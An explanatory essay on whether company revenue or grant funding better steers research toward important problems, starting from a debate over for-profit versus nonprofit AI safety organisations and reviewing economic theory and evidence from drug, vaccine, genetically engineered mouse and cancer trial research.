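# Commercial Revenue or Grants: How Funding Affects Whether Research Targets Real Problems

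## What does it mean for funding to steer research?

Research costs money long before it yields anything useful, so researchers depend on someone to pay for it in the meantime. Companies fund research from sales or investors' money, while governments and charities fund it mostly through grants. These funders want different things and look at different evidence, and over time researchers move towards projects their funders will support. Economists and historians of science have long argued about which funders choose well. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have recently taken up the same argument because most organisations in their field are nonprofits that depend on grants.

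Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups* that researchers on grants can work for years on the wrong problem, since they only have to keep persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers. Founders whose company depends on sales, they argue, find out when nobody buys, and then have to look for a problem that somebody will pay them to solve. Mawby and Landes accept that such companies often drift from their original mission, but they consider this an advantage when the mission was bad. They also accept that plenty of valuable safety work currently has no paying customer. Both have a stake in the matter, since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes helped start a programme for founders at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026) quotes at length a comment by Dave Orr, who makes a similar point from the nonprofit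 side. Orr writes that people at nonprofits do things that they hope matter and that sound good to funders, but seldom learn whether the work had any effect, because measurement is hard and funding comes round once a year.

Kat Woods, who advises people on careers in AI safety, makes the opposite claim. *Should you start a for profit AI safety org* argues that customers usually want their own lives to be better right away and do not much care whether a purchase improves the world. In Woods's view, customers therefore distort a researcher's aims massively, and more money only carries the researcher faster in the wrong direction. Funders distort those aims only slightly, because most of them also want to improve the world and just substitute their own judgement of how to do it. Woods still accepts companies as a fallback, since expensive research may have only a handful of possible funders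 and all of them may say no.

Neither side measures how often the outcome it fears happens. They also address partly different questions. Orr discusses how soon people learn that their work is useless, while Woods discusses what people aim at to begin with.

### The terms

A *real problem* is one whose solution would bring large benefits, counting benefits to people who cannot pay and people it has not yet affected. The *social value* of a result is its total benefit to everyone, which can differ greatly from the income it earns. Economists call the share of this value that a producer can collect *appropriability*. *America's new era of private science*, in the Hindustan Times, cites the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that firms received just 2.2% of the value of post-war innovation.

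*Misdirected work* is research that would not help with its stated problem even if it succeeded on its own terms. For example, a programme to treat a human disease is misdirected if it perfects a drug in mice that acts on a mechanism humans lack. A drug trial that tests a sensible idea and gets a negative result has failed, but it was not misdirected. Competent work on a trivial problem is not misdirected either, because it solves the problem it set out to solve. The phrase "the wrong problem" can refer to either misdirected or trivial work, but sales of a product don't test for both equally well. When customers buy a gadget, that is good evidence that it works but very little evidence that the problem it solves is important.

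A *steering signal* is the evidence that the people who control the money react to, such as sales, peer review scores or a grantmaker's own judgement. *Detection time* is the time from the start of misdirected work until those people know it is misdirected. It doesn't end when a junior researcher has private doubts or when a critic publishes a rebuttal that no funder reads.

*Revenue pressure* is the need to earn money from customers to keep working. *Investor capital* is money that someone gives for a share in a company, and it can cover years of work before any customer pays. *Grant funding* is money from a government or charity for research that the funder does not buy or sell.

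### Legal form, money, decisions and signals

Much of the AI safety dispute consists of advice on whether to register a nonprofit or a company. This choice of *legal form* settles less than the advice suggests, because it is separate from the organisation's *source of money*, its *decision rights* (the power to choose which project it pursues and by what method), and the steering signal.

Legal scholars faced the same problem decades ago. Henry Hansmann explained nonprofits as a response to buyers' difficulty in judging quality. Students, for example, might prefer a nonprofit college because they believe it puts education before profit. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, replied that Hansmann had failed to distinguish donors from customers, and that a nonprofit serving donors differs from one serving customers. Legal form also doesn't closely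 match how hard quality is to judge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) notes that most dental practices are for-profit, although patients can't easily assess the work.

Manifund is a nonprofit that runs a platform through which donors give to projects, and it pays most of its own costs from a 5% fee on those donations. Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* welcomes the fact that the organisation will close if people stop finding the platform useful. A nonprofit can face this kind of revenue pressure because the law bars it from selling shares, but not from charging customers. Fee income rises with the amount that donors send through the site, so it shows whether donors and grantees like the service, but not whether the funded projects do any good.

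**A start-up that lives on investor capital.** Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build a single product, an AI system that is far more capable than people and also safe. On its website Safe Superintelligence describes its work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in July 2026, when the company still had no product, as Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. That brought the total raised to a reported $8 billion, according to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

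Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case of something fairly common. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 such "neolabs", founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. One of them, Flapping Airplanes, wants to train AI models on less data. Its co-founder Ben Spector raised $180 million without a product idea or a near-term plan to make money, as Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports. By October 2026 the company had raised another $1 billion and, as Ámbito's *Neolabs* noted, still had nothing on sale.

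No customer steers these laboratories. Their investors look at the founders' talent, research idea and motives, much as a grantmaker would. One of Flapping Airplanes' backers told *The Wall Street Journal*, in a report republished by Mint, that he wants to know whether founders are "in it for 10 years". Manifund concedes that a start-up without a revenue model depends on the trust of venture capitalists, just as a nonprofit depends on the trust of grantmakers. The investors do eventually hope for a return, which may influence which ideas they back, but the quick correction that Mawby and Landes describe depends on having buyers.

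Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, and Xerox PARC to a maker of copying machines. The parent companies had plenty of customers, but the scientists in the laboratories did not have to find any. Bell Labs produced the transistor this way. The arrangement lasted as long as the parent company was willing to pay for it. According to the Hindustan Times, company laboratories failed to justify their upkeep, and large firms turned to buying start-ups that had come out of universities. Revenue pressure therefore reached the laboratories late, and it fell on whole institutions more than on particular projects.

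Public money can be revenue, as when a government agency buys something for its own use. The United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires a federal agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire something for the government's "direct benefit or use". When the main purpose is to support some public aim, the agency must use a grant or a cooperative agreement. These two differ in decision rights, because the agency is expected to be substantially involved in the recipient's work under a cooperative agreement but not under a grant. Two laboratories could therefore draw on the same public budget for the same public purpose and have quite different freedom to choose their methods.

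The European Commission's AI Office is an example of an agency acting as a customer. It must check whether makers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission sought contractors to help in its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) put the value at 9 million euros over six lots. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It will deliver threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. So a nonprofit is selling safety research to a buyer that will use it. Woods's objection to customers applies only weakly here, because this customer is buying on behalf of the public.

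### One project, two funding cycles

In a hypothetical example, three engineers want to build software that detects a fault occurring once in every ten million automated payment transactions. Each time it occurs, the firm running the system loses €1 million, and other firms and their customers lose €50 million. A typical firm runs 100,000 transactions a year, so it can expect the fault once a century. Its expected loss is therefore €10,000 a year, and the expected loss to everyone else is €500,000 a year. A perfect detector would be worth €510,000 per firm per year to society, but a firm that considered only its own losses would pay at most €10,000 a year for it.

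Suppose also that the work is misdirected. The engineers test their detector on faults they plant themselves, and it catches nearly all of them, but it misses natural faults, which look different.

In the *sales cycle*, an investor usually decides first. The investor sees the founders, a prototype and a guess about the size of the market. If the investor is unconvinced, the founders try one of the many others.

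Next they approach the head of security at a payment firm, who sees a demonstration on planted faults but remembers no real incident. A refusal from the firm comes within weeks, often with a reason. The firm may prefer a tool for a common, inexpensive fault that annoys its staff every day. The engineers then have to decide whether to build what the firm would pay for, a moment that Woods worries about and that Mawby and Landes welcome. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, expects buyers to come round because most of the problems lie in the future and people will pay once the problems affect them. That could take decades for a fault that strikes once a century.

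If the firm agrees to a three-month trial, its technicians judge the tool. They see false alarms, slow screens and clumsy menus, and will cancel over any of these. They almost certainly do not see the fault, because the chance that it occurs in 25,000 transactions is about 1 in 400. A year later a finance manager decides whether to renew, looking at an invoice and a year without incidents. That year would have looked the same with a working detector, a broken one or none. The engineers take a renewal as proof that the detector works, while a cancellation costs them income and forces them to change course or close.

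A large customer base can expose the flaw. With *n* customers, the average wait for the first natural fault is 100/*n* years, or twenty years with five customers and about five weeks with a thousand. The affected firm will then ask why the detector stayed silent. Revenue feedback can arrive within days or even seconds, as Manifund says, but only on matters that the user can notice.

The *grant cycle* begins before the engineers start writing a proposal, when a funder's staff decide which problems to support. The staff rely on arguments about what matters, so they can count in full the €500,000 that falls on outsiders. If they are not convinced that rare faults matter, they open no programme for them, and the engineers must recast the project or look for funding elsewhere.

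Reviewers or a single grantmaker then read the proposal, which gives a plan, the applicants' record and perhaps a rough estimate of the benefits. Manifund caricatures the person making this estimate as an overworked recent graduate. A good reviewer who thinks to ask whether planted faults resemble natural ones could catch the mistake before anyone spends money on the project. No step in the sales cycle gives anyone a comparable reason to ask. If the reviewers reject the proposal, the engineers must wait for another round, three to twelve months away by Manifund's estimate, and they have fewer funders to try than a start-up has investors.

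Once the money arrives, the engineers choose the method and the grantmaker mostly waits. At renewal, the grantmaker sees a progress report, some publications and a detection rate of, say, 97% on planted faults. It then funds the project for more years if convinced and ends it if not. This cycle can repeat without anyone ever testing the detector on a natural fault.

This raises two independent questions. The first is which source of money leads researchers to the problems whose solution has the greatest social value. The second is which source helps the people paying for research find out sooner when it is misdirected.

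## What does economic theory predict about companies and grants?

*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (Nelson, 1959) made the classic economic case for public funding of research, and *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) made a similar one. Both argued that companies do too little research because they can't collect enough of its benefits. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) argued that universities would have a role even if companies could patent everything. Its argument depends on who decides what scientists work on.

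### How much of the value a company can collect

Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The first buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost. Patents only partly solve this problem. Suppose someone runs elaborate tests and discovers that a certain metal withstands high heat. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for that reason. They also benefit another inventor who is prompted by the result to try chemically related metals, and the people who use what that inventor finds. No workable patent system could collect a payment from all of them.

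Let *S* be the social value of a project, *C* its cost, and *a* its appropriability. A company can collect *aS*, so it invests only if

*aS* > *C*,

but the project is worth doing for society whenever *S* > *C*. Companies therefore drop every project for which *aS* < *C* < *S*. For example, suppose a project costs €20 million and would be worth €100 million to everyone together. A company that can collect 10% of this would receive €10 million, so it drops the project, and society forgoes a net gain of €80 million.

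A company will still do research that benefits others, though, if it can capture enough of the benefit to cover its cost. Kiesling (2006) makes this point against the common belief that markets must undersupply anything whose benefits spread. If the company in the example could collect 25% of the benefit, it would receive €25 million and do the research. If it collected 2.2%, the average Nordhaus estimated, it would break even only on projects whose social value was about 45 times their cost. Companies presumably expect to capture more than 2.2% on the projects they choose.

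Appropriability also affects which profitable projects a company chooses. Suppose a company's laboratory has enough staff for only one of two projects, each costing €20 million. A better coating for luxury watches would be worth €30 million to society, and the company could collect 90% of that, or €27 million. A cheap test for a crop disease would be worth €200 million, but rivals would copy it, so the company could collect only 12%, or €24 million. Both projects would be profitable, but the company would choose the coating because it would earn €3 million more.

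Arrow expected the bias to be worst for basic research, whose results are used only in further research. The eventual uses of those results are hard to predict, so other researchers will probably offer too little for them. A company may be able to profit only by keeping the results from everyone else, which slows down other people's research.

Commercial incentives are also biased against major inventions, even if the inventor can charge every user. Suppose producers in a competitive industry make and sell something for €10 a unit, and an invention cuts the cost to €9. The inventor charges a royalty of €1 a unit, the price stays at €10, and the inventor collects the whole gain. If the saving is much larger, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall so that more people buy. Suppose customers buy 14 − *P* units at a price of *P* euros, and the invention cuts the cost to €2. The best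 royalty is then €6 a unit, so the price falls to €8. The inventor earns €36 on six units, and customers gain €10. Another €18 of potential benefit is lost because people who would pay more than €2 but less than €8 don't buy.

Risk discourages companies too. Inventors can't easily insure themselves against failure, since anyone who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. Arrow saw large companies with many small projects as a partial solution. In theory, a long wait for results matters less than people often suppose. *R and D is a huge externality* notes that an owner about to retire still has reason to care about the company's long-term research, because a buyer will pay for the company's prospects. The length of cancer trials, discussed below, offers one way to check whether companies are really this patient.

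Arrow concluded that the government, or another body that does not answer to profit and loss, has to fund some research. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, recalls that he also argued that basic research usually belongs in universities and public laboratories, because they are more inclined than companies to publish their findings.

If the only problem were that companies can't capture the full value of their research, stronger patents could achieve much of what grants do. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, treat direct subsidies and stronger property rights as the federal government's two basic tools. The United States strengthened property rights with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities patent discoveries they make with federal money. University scientists received 500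 patents in 1982 and more than 3,100 in 1998. By Arrow's reasoning, the Act should mostly have helped, but many people in biotechnology complained that patents on early discoveries were holding back later ones.

### Who decides what scientists work on

Aghion and colleagues wanted to know whether those complaints could make sense even if patents worked perfectly. In their model, a scientist or university can sell exclusive rights to an idea at any stage of its development. The only difference between a university and a company is that university scientists choose how to work on an idea, whereas a company's owner can tell its scientists what to do. Scientists like having that choice, so they accept lower pay at a university.

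A line of research has *k* stages. It yields a product worth *V* if every stage succeeds, and nothing otherwise. In the simplest version, one scientist works on each stage. The scientist can take a practical approach, which succeeds with probability *p*, or an alternative that may be more fun but never moves the line forward. Nobody knows which approach the scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the idea. The probability that it is the practical one is α. Having to take the less preferred approach is as bad for the scientist as losing *z* in pay.

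The university pays *R*, the wage the scientist could earn in another occupation. It lets the scientist choose the approach, so the stage succeeds with probability α*p*. The company always orders the practical approach, so the stage succeeds with probability *p*. But scientists know they will dislike the company's orders with probability 1 − α, so they ask for a wage of *R* + (1 − α)*z* to work there.

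Let *N* be the value of succeeding at the current stage. At the last stage this is *V*, and at earlier stages it is the expected value of the rest of the line. The expected payoffs are:

University: α*pN* − *R*

Company: *pN* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*

The company's payoff minus the university's is (1 − α)(*pN* − *z*), so as long as α is below 1, the company does better exactly when *pN* > *z*. *R* doesn't appear because both employers pay it. α doesn't affect which employer does better, because the two arrangements lead to different work only when the scientist would rather do something else. In those cases the company gains a probability *p* of earning *N* but has to compensate the scientist with *z*.

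*N* grows as the product gets closer, while *z* stays the same. A line of research should therefore start at a university, if it needs one at all, and move to a company later. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that requires ten successful stages. At the last stage, the scientists' salaries hardly matter compared with the fortune that could be lost if they pursued other work. If the chance of completing the other nine stages is only one in a thousand, success at the first is worth about $10 million, and halving the wage bill may be worth some loss of focus.

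### An illustration with three stages

An example with invented figures has three stages, with *V* = 10,000, *p* = 0.2, *R* = 10, *z* = 100 and α = 0.5. The university pays 10 and the company pays 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, with each later stage going to whichever employer does it better.

| Stage | Value of success (*N*) | University (0.1*N* − 10) | Company (0.2*N* − 60) | Better choice |
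|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 990 | 1,940 | Company |
| 2 | 1,940 | 184 | 328 | Company |
| 1 | 328 | 22.8 | 5.6 | University |

Starting at the university halves the chance that the line ever yields a product, from 0.8% to 0.4%, which lowers the product's expected value from 80 to 40. Expected spending on wages falls by more, from 74.4 to 17.2, so starting at the university is the better choice. The university's advantage here is that it is cheaper, and its scientists are no better than the company's at picking problems.

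If the product were worth 9,000 instead, a company would expect to lose 2.4 on the whole line and would not start it. If a university did the first stage, the line would be worth 18.8. Some research can therefore start only at a university, even though a company will make money from it later.

A university can also sell an idea too soon. In the original example, a licensing office that took any positive offer before stage 1 would sell a line worth 22.8 for at most 5.6. Selling early can make success less likely if employers choose how many scientists to hire. Aghion and colleagues work through a line of eight stages in which university scientists cost nothing. The best plan keeps three stages at the university and gives a 7.8% chance of a product. Selling after one stage cuts this to 4.4%, because the company pays higher wages and so hires only about two scientists for the next stage.

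These results depend on how large a pay cut scientists will accept for their freedom. The company in the illustration pays six times as much as the university, which is far from realistic. Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received and found pay differences of roughly 20–30%. Such a small gap is a problem for the simple version of the model. The university beats the company only if *pN* is below *z*, and it covers its own costs only if α*pN* is above *R*. Both can hold only if α*z* > *R*. When the company pays 25% more than the university, α must be above 0.8, so the university is useful only if its scientists would choose the practical approach more than 80% of the time without being told to.

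Aghion and colleagues think that job offers understate the true gap. Some scientists would not work for a company at any salary, so they never have an offer from one. Companies also have to pay supervisors, whom the simple model ignores. More interestingly, they argue that scientists who stray from their assigned work may discover something.

### The branch that a company shuts down

In an extension of the model, the alternative approach sometimes produces an idea that starts entirely new lines of research. If *B* is the expected value of those lines, the company does better only when *pN* > *z* + *B*. In the three-stage illustration, suppose that scientists who follow their own interests at stage 2 have a one-in-ten chance of opening up new lines worth 3,000, so *B* is 300. Since *pN* is 388 and *z* + *B* is 400, stage 2 is now better done at the university too. Aghion and colleagues assume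 that the company gets nothing from the new lines because the work is too far from the market to be profitable at company wages.

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005), in the working-paper version of *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, discuss Myriad, a biotechnology firm with exclusive rights to commercial uses of two breast cancer genes. Such a firm might neglect a promising use of the genes even though it could hire more scientists or license its patents to others. Suppose one project is two stages from the market and a more basic one is five stages away. The basic project may be worth more than the applied one at university wages and still lose money at company wages. The firm will then put all its scientists on the applied project. This shows how a patent owner could shut down valuable research, but it isn't evidence that Myriad did.

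Another reason, according to the working paper, is that scientists may know more than the owner. If the owner orders everyone to take whichever of two approaches looks better at the outset, nobody finds out whether the other would have worked. University scientists who try both find out, and companies can later use what they learn. Without that knowledge, a company could stay with a misdirected approach for longer.

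Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg as some support for their picture of narrow companies. It followed 49 companies with venture capital from their first business plans until three years after they went public, and only one changed its core business. All 49 did well enough to go public, so most had little reason to change. The study therefore seems to be only weak evidence against Mawby and Landes, who expect founders to look for a new problem when nobody buys.

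Real companies are also less strict than the one in the model. 3M and Google, for instance, have let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues allow for this in a version of the model where owners must make an effort to learn which approach is practical. When the owner doesn't know, scientists choose for themselves. Owners make more effort as the product gets closer, so a company resembles a university early on and becomes stricter later. Universities still have a role because an owner can't credibly promise not to interfere.

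### A test on genetically engineered mice

Aghion and Dewatripont later tested these ideas with Julian Kolev, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010) examines the history of research with two kinds of genetically engineered mice, which biologists use to study human diseases. In Knock-out mice, scientists have switched off a particular gene. In Cre-lox mice, they can control a gene in one type of tissue. Companies rushed to patent and then quickly lost interest. Universities and other public institutions kept publishing over a long period, and their patents rose and fell more gradually.

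The model predicts this pattern, but it could have other causes. The researchers counted only patents granted by December 2009, so they probably missed some of the later applications. That would exaggerate the decline, though not obviously more for companies than for universities. Companies also have little reason to publish, so the near absence of company papers doesn't show that companies did no exploratory research.

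Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used a better test in *Of Mice and Academics*. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on Cre-lox mice and on Oncomice, which are prone to cancer. Academics who wanted a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit their sharing of mice, and give DuPont a claim on income from anything they developed. In 1998 and 1999, after years of protests, DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed on free and simple access for academics. Access to Knock-out mice and mice with spontaneous mutations did not change, so they served as a comparison.

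The researchers tracked citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new mouse. The agreements affected 130 of these mice. After a transition period, annual citations to the papers on those 130 mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group. The increase was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that, so it wasn't just a brief burst of pent-up demand.

Much of the growth came from newcomers and new topics. Citations by senior authors who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was not statistically significant. New keywords became 26% more common, while familiar ones did not increase. The effect also depended on how each mouse had been restricted. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to obtain, and citations to them in basic science journals more than doubled after the agreement, with no change in applied journals. Oncomice had already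 been available from a nonprofit laboratory, but DuPont had claims on any product that came out of the work. Citations to them rose by 57% in applied journals and did not rise significantly in basic ones.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the later published version, found no drop in the creation of new mice either. Weaker patent rights might have caused a drop by discouraging inventors.

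This is good evidence that an owner's control over an idea narrows what other people do with it. It is much weaker evidence on whether universities choose better projects than companies. About 97.5% of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution, so the study mostly compares academics who had more freedom with academics who had less. New keywords also don't show whether the new research helped anyone.

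### Customers, grantmakers and value

In the 2008 model, a company has nothing to sell until the last stage succeeds, and until then it relies on investors, who will fund any stage with a positive expected return. The model fits Safe Superintelligence better than it fits a start-up that depends on sales. Such a start-up would have to find something to sell along the way, which should make it even less willing than the company in the model to start a long line of research.

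The model also assumes that everyone sees immediately whether a stage has succeeded. This rules out cases where researchers spend years perfecting a fault detector that works only on planted faults, so the model can't predict how long such a mistake would last. Predicting that requires a separate model of detection time, which appears below with the evidence on companies.

Nelson came to think that both early papers had treated uncertainty too neatly. Researchers often don't even imagine the path a technology ends up taking, so they can't put a probability on it. If that is right, nobody can work out in advance the exact stage at which a company should take over from a university. Nelson concludes that progress depends on many competing attempts by people who disagree about what is promising. Nelson also dislikes explaining universities as a response to market failure, because we can infer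 little about how well universities do something from the fact that markets do it badly. For the same reason, a market failure doesn't show that a grantmaker would do better.

Grantmakers hardly appear in either theory. Aghion and colleagues mostly imagine a well-intentioned agency that funds whatever has the highest expected value, though they do wonder whether rewarding academics for citations leads to fads. But a grantmaker has no price to go by. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) explains that the social value of an idea is hard to express as a willingness to pay. Grantmakers have to estimate it, and they will tend to choose projects they have overestimated. Suppose ten proposals are each worth €20 million, and reviewers' estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere from €10 million to €30 million. The highest of the ten estimates will average about €28 million.

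Arrow recognised the problem and left it open, writing that deciding which contracts to let was a more serious matter than deciding how to pay for them. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them and gave the winner a production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile could cost up to $2 billion to develop, which no company could risk, so the Air Force chose from drawings and estimates and then paid for the development. Companies made optimistic estimates, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic ones. Grant applicants are in much the same position as those companies, since they too have to make promises before they have results.

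The last gap is that the 2008 model defines value, *V*, as the commercial value of a marketable product. *V* therefore includes the full value of a product that only takes customers from a rival, but excludes benefits to people who can't pay. Perfect patents don't solve this, because an inventor who can charge every user still can't collect from someone with no money.

Counting those people changes the advice. Suppose the product of the three-stage line, which would earn a company 9,000, is worth 50,000 to society. A company still won't start the line. With the product valued at 50,000, the line is worth 182.8 if a university does the first stage and lets its scientist choose what to work on, but 325.6 if someone pays the higher wage and directs the scientist from the start. When a problem is this important, letting scientists choose their own work loses more value than it saves in wages,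 even at an early stage. The best funder, which the model doesn't include, would count the whole 50,000 and also tell scientists what to work on, as a government agency can when it buys research under contract.

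## Does the need for revenue lead research to the problems that matter most?

Economists have tested these predictions mainly on medicines, because regulators and registries record trials and new products, and illness and death give a rough measure of how much each problem matters. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval. Companies have to fund those years with investor capital or sales of older drugs, so they choose projects by forecasting sales.

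### How strongly sales steer research

Large markets may attract research, but good drugs also create large markets, so a simple comparison can't show which came first. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) addressed this problem by using changes in the age of the US population. They estimated how much people of each age use each type of drug, then calculated its potential market, meaning how large the market would have been if the population's ages and incomes had changed but these habits had not. Over 30 years, the ageing of the baby boomers shrank the markets for drugs taken mostly by young people and enlarged those for drugs taken by middle-aged people. Approvals of new drugs moved the same way. A 1% increase in the potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, excluding generics. Actual markets also seem to grow by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%,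 so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They estimate that a 10% larger market brings only 2.3% more new drugs, and that each additional drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue. They consider this plausible because manufacturing and distribution use up about half the revenue, leaving $1.25 billion to pay for a drug that costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a far higher estimate, that approvals rose by about 2.8% for each 1% of market growth after Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, extended its coverage of prescription drugs. The estimates differ by a factor of twelve, but all three show research increasing with market size.

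*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examined three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a compensation fund that shielded the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began covering the full cost of flu vaccination. The government wanted more people to get existing vaccines, but companies also started developing new ones. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the six affected diseases rose 2.5-fold compared with trials for other diseases, usually after about a year. Each extra dollar of expected annual sales led companies to invest about six cents more a year.

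Much of this research did little good. For most of the six diseases, Finkelstein estimates that the new vaccines only took sales from existing ones, though the waste was small. In one case, though, the new research was worth even more than the additional vaccinations that the policy was meant to achieve. Finkelstein found no increase in animal tests or patents, which come earlier in the process, but the data on these stages were poor, so an increase could have gone unnoticed.

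Sales direct research well when the buyers suffer from the problem themselves, can tell whether a product solves it, and can afford to pay. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of a market close to this ideal, air conditioners sold by the retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980 the typical model became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, its price stayed about the same and its efficiency improved a lot. The households that bought the air conditioners also paid the electricity bills, so they had good reason to want efficient ones.

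Medicine meets these conditions only with help. Patients usually can't judge a drug by taking it, so the US Food and Drug Administration requires trials. Insurers pay much of the bill. The government's recommendations largely determine demand for vaccines, and it buys at least half of all childhood vaccines. Companies worked on hepatitis B because public officials had already decided that the disease mattered, which led the companies to expect sales.

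### Drugs that take too long to test

The FDA normally approves a cancer drug only after trials show that it helps patients live longer or delays the return of their cancer. These trials take much longer when the patients are less ill. Budish, Roin and Williams compare two prostate cancer trials in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013). One treated patients whose cancer had spread. Researchers followed them for a median of 12.8 months, found that the drug added 3.9 months of life, and finished the trial in three years. The other treated patients whose cancer had not spread. It needed a median follow-up of 9.1 years and took 18 years to complete. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the long one.

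Long trials use up patent life. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin, because a competitor might otherwise patent the drug first. If the trials take 18 years, the company has only two years to sell the drug before others can copy it.

Budish and colleagues turn this into a simple model. *M* is the number of years a company can expect to sell a drug without competition, and *L* is the number of years the drug can be expected to be useful, with later years given less weight in both. If the drug earns the company π a year under patent, the company develops it when *M*π exceeds the cost *C*. If the drug would be worth *v* a year to society at a competitive price, society would want it developed whenever *Lv* exceeds *C*. Appropriability therefore depends partly on *M*/*L*, the share of the drug's useful life that the patent covers.

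Suppose the drug goes on sale *t* years after the company files a patent that lasts *T* years. Let δ be the weight that society gives to a year of use compared with the year before, allowing for the chance that something better has replaced the drug. For a company that is as patient as society,

*M*/*L* = 1 − δᵀ⁻ᵗ.

A company that is less patient multiplies the weight by a further η each year, where η is below 1. The share then becomes

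*M*/*L* = [(1 − δ)/(1 − ηδ)] × (ηᵗ − ηᵀδᵀ⁻ᵗ).

The following figures assume a 20-year patent, a δ of 0.95 and, for the impatient company, an η of 0.95.

| Years from patent to sale | Patent years left | *M*/*L*, patient company | *M*/*L*, impatient company |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 17 | 58% | 36% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 20% |
| 18 | 2 | 10% | 4% |

A long delay in getting results reduces a drug's value to society, but it reduces the company's reward by more. Even a company that didn't mind waiting for its profits could therefore choose a drug that gives dying patients two more months over one that prevents the disease.

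Budish and colleagues matched US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of the patients who could enrol. They divided 80 types of cancer into 201 groups by how far the disease had spread. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom live for five years. About 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer had not spread, about 70% of whom live that long. Around 500 trials tried to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost made little difference.

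This pattern could have more innocent causes, such as early cancers being harder to treat or patients caring less about new treatments for them. Leukaemias and lymphomas, cancers of the blood and lymph system, offer a way to check. The FDA has long accepted *surrogate endpoints* for these cancers, meaning early measurements that predict whether a treatment will extend life. For example, doctors can count blood cells to see whether a leukaemia is in remission, without waiting years to see who survives. Among approved drugs with available records, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% of those for other cancers.

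Blood cancers with better survival rates did not have fewer trials, so harder science or lower demand alone probably doesn't explain why early cancers attracted fewer. Where patients die quickly and a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which suggests that the difference isn't just that blood cancers are easier to study.

This comparison shows that shorter trials attract more research. It doesn't show that companies respond too strongly, because a government that cared only about patients would also prefer shorter trials. The researchers therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones, so public funders also favored shorter trials, though less strongly. The comparison is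 rough because about half the trials did not report who sponsored them. Publicly funded trials also often test new uses of existing drugs, which ties them to what companies have already developed.

Cancer prevention shows the same pattern. Each of the six drugs or vaccines that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied either on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials. Tamoxifen was already on sale as a cancer treatment when a publicly funded trial showed that it could prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines could show that their vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting for cancers to develop.

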